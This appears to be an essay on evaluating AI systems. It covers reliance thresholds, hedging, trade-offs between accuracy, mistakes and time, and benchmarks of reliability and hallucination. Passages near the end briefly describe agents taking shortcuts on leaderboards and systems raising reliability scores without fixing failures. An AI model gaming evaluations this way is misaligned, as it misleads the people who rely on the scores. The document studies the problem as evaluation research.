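Here β is the harm from a mistake and λ is the cost of working out the answer. If the recommendation has a probability p of being right, and the person working alone has a probability a, accepting is at least as good when

p − β(1 − p) ≥ a − β(1 − a) − λ

which simplifies to

p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

Suppose the person is always right, a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good (β = 1), and the effort of working out the answer cancels half the value of getting it right (λ = 0.5). The person should then accept any recommendation that is at least 75% likely to be right. If a mistake is five times as harmful (β = 5), the threshold rises to about 92%. If the person is right only 80% of the time and β = 1, the threshold is 55%.

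This also improves on the definition of appropriate reliance above. Under the two-by-two table, someone who accepts an answer with a 95% chance of being right is overrelying if it turns out to be wrong, even though they followed the best rule.

The formula shows how a more accurate model can be less helpful to the person using it. The invented models below each handle 100 cases and report accurate confidence to a person who follows the 75% threshold.

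| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Cases at 95% confidence | 40 (38 right) | 60 (57 right) |
| Other cases | 60 at 70% (42 right) | 40 at 50% (20 right) |
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| Cases the person works out alone | 60 | 40 |
| Right final decisions | 98 | 97 |
| Team's total score | 66 | 74 |

Model M is more accurate, but its advantage is in cases where the person ignores it. Model N saves the person 20 cases of work but results in one more mistake.

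Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to improve the joint performance of the classifier and a simulated person. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The team's expected score, calculated from the classifier's own probabilities, rose in 10 of 12 tests, but the score based on actual right and wrong decisions fell in all eight tests on real data. On one credit dataset, training made the classifier uncertain about every case, so the simulated person made all the decisions.

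The arithmetic is sound, but this way of training mostly failed. The expected score was itself a proxy, and optimising it lowered the score it stood for. The study also had no human participants. It assumed that people trust stated confidence and act rationally on it, which the experiments on hedging give reason to doubt.

### If every answer comes with a warning

People may learn to ignore hedges if they see too many, and they would be right to do so if the hedges were uninformative. If a system gets 5 of every 100 answers wrong and hedges half its answers at random, a hedged answer is no more likely to be wrong than any other. If it instead hedges ten answers, including three of the five mistakes, 30% of hedged answers are wrong, compared with about 2% of the others, so users have a good reason to notice the hedges. Designers can remedy tiresome hedging by first improving how well the system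 distinguishes answers that are likely to be wrong, then having it hedge less often.

Kim and colleagues hedged half of all replies and still saw an effect. People in the first-person group became more cautious even about replies without a hedge, with overreliance of 56%, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. But sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, so we can't tell from them what happens after six months. Some participants were already cynical, and one thought the system hedged "to absolve it of responsibility" if it was wrong.

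Rare hedges carry their own risk, because users may assume that an answer without a hedge is safe. When the system in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* hedged according to its own uncertainty, users' acceptance of the errors it didn't hedge rose from 56% to 62%. This increase may be due to chance, but a developer who adds hedges should measure whether users accept more of the unhedged errors.

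### Preferring a direct answer

Many users prefer a plain answer to a careful one and, as with fast answers, this preference can be reasonable. In the car experiment, the language model saved 1.8 minutes per choice, worth 90 cents at $30 an hour. If one choice in 20 is as difficult as the last pair, the model's users would make about 2.3 extra mistakes per 100 choices. The plain answer is then the better choice unless a mistake costs more than about $39, which favours it for choosing a film but not a delivery van.

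But the participants' reliability ratings suggest that they didn't know how often the tool was wrong. A short mark on doubtful answers keeps most of the tool's speed. It adds a few seconds when the answer is correct, and people go back to searching mainly when the answer may be wrong.

A harder objection is that overriding what users say they like is paternalistic. Adults can choose an encouraging assistant over a critical one, and it isn't clear that a software company is entitled to decide what counts as a good decision about someone else's career. OpenAI partly accepts this. It said that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and it promised a choice of personalities and more control over the model's behaviour.

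The objection is strong for tone but much weaker for facts. A thumbs-up for a pleasant reply doesn't show that the user would agree to be misled. A product can let people turn off lengthy caveats and still show that a particular figure is doubtful. Developers could also ask for a second rating once users know how things turned out. That would leave the judgement with the user, although many people won't reply and some outcomes take years.

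### From the laboratory to daily use

Most participants in these experiments were Americans paid a fixed fee to answer questions chosen by someone else. Kim and colleagues point out that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. They might check more because more is at stake, or less because nobody has asked them to judge an answer. The systems were also much worse than current ones. Even the 2026 experiment on medical questions used GPT-4o mini, and half the replies participants saw were wrong. Someone who sees only one error a month gets far less practice at spotting errors than these participants did.

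The results are therefore more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size. For instance, long explanations increased trust across three models and two kinds of question. The size of the 8.9-point gain from first-person hedges, however, depends heavily on how often the system was wrong.

None of the experiments followed people long enough to see whether they came back. The closest measure is that participants wanted to use a system less when it said "I'm not sure", and these were the same participants whose answers improved. If a company added such hedges and saw fewer return visits, it would still have to find out whether people left because they were irritated or because they had learned when to look elsewhere.

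## How to evaluate trade-offs between goals

If a company adds hedges to its AI's answers, users may make better decisions but return less often. The company then has to judge how much it would trade one for the other. Evaluators have five main ways to make such comparisons, and each depends on an assumption that is easy to miss.

| Method | Result | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Report several metrics side by side | A row of numbers for each system | Readers will weigh the numbers sensibly |
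| Remove any system that another beats on every measure | A shortlist | The measures cover everything that matters |
| Combine the measures into one score | A ranking | One set of costs suits every user |
| Set minimum standards | Pass or fail, then a ranking of those that pass | The standard is in the right place |
| Test users' decisions | The share of good decisions | The trial resembles real use |

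### From a row of numbers to a shortlist

In 2022 a Stanford team launched HELM, which reported seven measures for language models, including accuracy, calibration and efficiency. Results like these are informative, but readers still have to decide how much each measure matters, which is the hardest part. In the invented example at the start, System A gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, while System B gets 66 right, 9 wrong and declines 25. Choosing between them means deciding whether System A's 4 extra right answers matter more than its 21 extra wrong ones. A leaderboard also has to rank systems by some measure, and Humanity's Last Exam uses accuracy.

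Evaluators can sometimes rule out a system without weighing one measure against another. Suppose System C gets 64 questions right and 10 wrong, takes five seconds per question and shows no sources. System B does better on all of these measures, so nobody has a reason to choose C, however much they care about speed or mistakes. Economists say that B dominates C. The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that no other system dominates. Artificial Analysis draws such a frontier on a plot of AA-Omniscience net scores against cost.

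Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is faster and more accurate, while B makes fewer mistakes and shows its sources. The shortlist gets longer as evaluators add measures, because a system stays on it by being the best at any one of them. For example, a system that answered in half a second but was always wrong would stay on the shortlist if it were the fastest.

### Putting a price on mistakes and time

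To choose between A and B, an evaluator has to state what a mistake costs. If a wrong answer loses L points, as before, the scores per 100 questions are

System A: 70 − 30L

System B: 66 − 9L

System B leads once L is above 4/21, or about 0.19. At L = 1 it leads by 17 points. But it also takes 400 seconds to get through the questions, compared with 100 for System A. If each second of waiting costs c points, B stays ahead only when

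c < (21L − 4) / 300

At L = 1, B's 300 extra seconds outweigh its lead if each second is worth more than about 0.057 points. For a user whose time is worth $30 an hour, a second is worth about 0.8 cents, so B is the better choice at L = 1 if a right answer is worth more than about 15 cents.

| Points lost for a mistake (L) | B's lead before counting time | Cost per second that cancels it | Value of a right answer above which B is better |
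|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 points | 0.022 points | 38 cents |
| 1 | 17 points | 0.057 points | 15 cents |
| 3 | 59 points | 0.197 points | 4 cents |
| 9 | 185 points | 0.617 points | 1 cent |

This score gives B no credit for its sources. Suppose users open the sources for 25 of B's answers, spend 30 seconds on each, catch three of the nine mistakes and treat those three questions as unanswered. At L = 1, they gain 3 points for 750 seconds of checking, which is worthwhile only if a second is worth less than 0.004 points. At L = 9, they gain 27 points, and the limit rises to 0.036. The sources could therefore be worth a lot or almost nothing, depending on the stakes and on whether users open them.

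The formula also leaves out what happens after B declines a question. The user may find the answer elsewhere in a minute, or may ask a worse system. The formula gives the same weight to every mistake, although one of the 100 questions might be about a film's release date and another about a drug dose.

A hundred questions are also too few to settle the comparison. If the two systems' results on each question were unrelated, chance would typically shift B's 17-point lead by about 11 points in either direction. With 2,500 questions, the typical shift would be about 2 points.

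### Minimum standards

When an evaluator combines speed and accuracy into a single score, enough speed can make up for any number of mistakes. An evaluator who finds that unacceptable can set a limit that a system must meet to be considered at all. If the limit is 10 wrong answers per 100 questions, System B passes and System A fails, however fast it is. Only System A meets a limit of two seconds per question, so an evaluator who sets both limits would reject both systems.

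With a limit of 10 mistakes, a system that makes 10 passes and one that makes 11 fails, although users would hardly notice the difference. Chance also matters a good deal near the limit. If B's true error rate is 9%, it would still make more than 10 mistakes on about 29% of new sets of 100 questions.

A legal benchmark shows how much a limit can change a ranking. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, wrote 120 private tasks, such as reviewing a set of contracts and reporting on them, across 24 areas of legal practice. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, three language models judge each piece of work against a list of criteria. The score for a task is the share of judges that find the work meets every criterion. But if the work contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, the task scores zero. Artificial Analysis added this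 rule because Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which work lawyers prefer.

| | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 11.1% | 91.5% | 0.05 | $1.92 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |

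(All four at their maximum reasoning setting.)

Muse Spark 1.3 meets more of the criteria than Astra for Law but gets less than half of Astra's score, probably because of its hallucinations. Scores are low overall mostly because a system must meet every criterion in a task to get credit for it. If a task had 40 criteria and a system had an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each, it would meet all 40 only about 10% of the time.

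In the same data, adding a measure lengthens the shortlist. Of the leaderboard's top 15 entries, 14 have a published cost. On score and cost alone, four of these make the shortlist because no other entry dominates them. Including the share of criteria met as a third measure adds three more, among them Muse Spark 1.3, which has the most material hallucinations of the 15.

Changing a benchmark's rules also makes its old scores hard to compare with new ones. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark without the hallucination check, Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%. Its successor scored 7.2% on version 1.1, which added the check and also changed the tasks and judges, so the lower score doesn't show that the newer model is worse. Vals AI runs Harvey's benchmark separately and warns that its results aren't comparable with Artificial Analysis's either.

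### Rubrics that give partial credit

OpenAI's HealthBench also grades with lists of criteria, but it adds up points across them. Physicians wrote the rubrics for its 5,000 health conversations, and each criterion is worth positive or negative points. A language model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the reply's total as a share of the maximum. Here is an invented rubric for a reply to somebody with chest pain.

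| Criterion | Points | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency help | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the warning signs | +4 | Yes | No |
| Admits what a chatbot can't judge without an examination | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a wrong dose | −8 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 9/17 (53%) | 13/17 (76%) |

Rubrics are a promising way to score an admission of uncertainty, because an answer key could hardly reward the third criterion. But under a rubric, good advice elsewhere in a reply can make up for a wrong dose. If the wrong dose lost only 3 points, Reply 1 would beat Reply 2 by 82% to 76%. Under the Harvey benchmark's rule, both would score zero, Reply 1 for a false statement that could mislead the reader and Reply 2 for a missing explanation. That standard is sensible for a document that a lawyer will send to a client, but it would give a careful chatbot and a dangerous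 one the same score.

### Trials with users

None of these scores measures whether anybody opens System B's sources. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to one system or the other, give everyone the same decisions to make and count the good ones. They could also measure overreliance and underreliance.

Detecting small differences takes a lot of people. If 70% of decisions were good with System A and 75% with System B, and each person made one decision, researchers would need about 1,250 people per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. In the experiment on choosing cars, 90 people were enough because the gap on the difficult pair was much larger (93% against 47%).

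No company can run a trial like this for every candidate model. But an occasional trial could show which easily measured metric best predicts good decisions, and developers could rely on that metric between trials. The trial has to use decisions that somebody can mark as good or bad, which is simple when the decision depends on a van's cargo space and much harder when it is about whether to change careers.

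### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Even accuracy can mean different things. Most benchmarks run each question once, but people who use a system every day also need it to answer correctly when they repeat or reword a question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question and used the results to estimate the chance that a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in total.

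| | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get a question right on all 16 tries. Some drop is expected, since a model with an independent 97% chance on each try would succeed on all 16 only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest from questions that it got right only some of the time. Users can learn to avoid the questions a model always gets wrong, but they can't predict when it will fail on the others.

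Ranking the 18 models by repeated success instead of success on a single try swaps only two neighbouring pairs. But the gaps between models are very different. Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 on all 16 tries.

Success on all 16 tries is a more useful measure than single-try accuracy for deciding how long a model should reason. At its lowest tested effort, GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 14 reasoning tokens instead of 204. Its single-try accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, but its rate of success on all 16 tries fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A team that looked only at single tries would think the faster setting did almost no harm to accuracy. For Gemini 4 Neon, however, cutting reasoning from 9,852 tokens to 787 made no measurable difference to either figure.

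The questions aren't a fair sample of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had got wrong. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right without a calculator or the web, which is lower than the best models scored on a single try. Nobody tested whether a person could get 16 in a row.

The benchmark also scores any failure to answer as a mistake. Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, which lowered its score on all 16 from 67.4% to 63.0%. Penalising a refusal to count coffee mugs is reasonable, but a developer who optimised this measure would have no reason to teach a model to admit that it can't make out a picture.

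The gap is wider for agents, systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one of its two settings, the model it calls Sol completed 20 tasks at least once but only eight every time. Gemini completed 19 at least once and none every time.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to separate an agent's reliability from its accuracy. It uses 12 metrics in four groups.

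| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How well the agent copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results |

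The metric for consistent outcomes shows how this differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

Two agents can both be 60% accurate but differ in how consistent they are. An agent that succeeds on the same 60% of tasks in every run scores 1 for consistency, while one that succeeds in three out of five runs on every task scores 0.04. The first agent is much easier to use, because its owner can give the tasks it always fails to somebody else.

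Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, running each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and combining them. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. Over 24 months, overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse. So on GAIA, better calibration didn't make it easier to tell which results to check.

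Mistakes in an answer key can distort these measures. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team tested agents on the other 26 and compared the results with those on the full set. On the clean tasks, accuracy rose significantly, predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, and calibration improved most. An agent that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 90 right is perfectly calibrated. If the key marks 10 of those correct answers wrong, the agent's measured accuracy falls to 80% and it looks overconfident by 10 percentage points.

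The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that they ran each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A language model judged the safety violations. They also turned off random sampling wherever a model allowed it, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

One objection is that reliability will improve on its own as models improve, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Humanity's First Exam gives this some support, because the models with the best single-try accuracy were also the most reliable. Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The flat results on GAIA support their view, at least for agents.

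### When the evaluation is at fault

A language model that grades a benchmark may give hedged answers lower scores, because it could plausibly have the same bias as the reward models described earlier.

Suppose a system gives 60 plain answers, 54 of them correct, and 40 hedged answers, 24 of them correct. If the grader marks a quarter of the correct hedged answers wrong, the system's measured accuracy falls from 78% to 72%. The measured accuracy of the hedged answers falls from 60% to 45%, so hedging looks like a stronger sign of error than it is. Evaluators can check for this by giving the grader pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge.

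Such a bias would affect some companies more than others. A language model found hedges in 39% of the wrong answers that Anthropic's models gave on Humanity's First Exam, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge put Anthropic's figure at 26%, so graders don't agree on what counts as a hedge. Kelly and colleagues didn't label hedges in the right answers, so it's unclear whether the hedges were informative.

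The weight given to each goal can also decide which system scores highest. Rabanser and colleagues weight consistency, predictability and robustness equally in their overall score. Suppose one agent scores 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95 on these, and another scores 0.80, 0.75 and 0.80. The first has the higher overall score, 0.80 to 0.78. If consistency counts double, the second scores higher, 0.79 to 0.75. They suggest adjusting the weights to suit each use. They leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average.

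Evaluators can avoid much of the argument over weights by publishing the point at which a ranking changes. Users can apply a statement such as "System B is better if a mistake does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good." Scores of 57 and 40 that assume a one-point penalty for mistakes are useful only to people who accept that penalty.

A new metric can also become a target. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. An agent that failed every task with 0% confidence, like the extreme model described earlier, would get perfect scores for both outcome consistency and Brier score. These measures therefore mean little unless accuracy is reported alongside them.

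Agents may also find shortcuts. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard as a response to this problem and to the wide variation in what agents cost to run. The leaderboard reports several measures and automatically checks the agents' logs for shortcuts.

Keeping questions secret prevents developers from training on them. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and withheld 432. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience and found that the public scores were only 0.2 points lower on average. This is good evidence that developers hadn't simply trained on the public questions. Developers can still train towards the scoring rule even when the questions are secret, so the rule has to reward behaviour that users would want.

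### What developers publish

Readers who know what shares of questions a model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined can score it using any penalty they choose for wrong answers. Some developers now report all three shares, as Anthropic did in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI did in its comparison of gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini. By OpenAI's figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher than o4-mini if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 4% of the credit for a right one.

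Written guidance is less precise. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states the general aim of making models useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. Kalai and colleagues found that the company's guidance ranks abstaining below a right answer and above a wrong one. This means only that L is greater than zero, so either A or B could be the better system.

According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 edition says models should be honest about uncertainty and produce work that people can rely on. OpenAI wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. That is a reasonable approach when the penalty for a mistake varies from one user to the next, but the model then has to estimate how serious a mistake would be.

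Mowshowitz's main new criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) is that many of the examples added to the spec have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. One difficult case is whether to give a worried user a guess about two medicines when the model is 70% confident in it. A developer could make its position much clearer by publishing a few examples like this and stating how confident the model should be before it answers.
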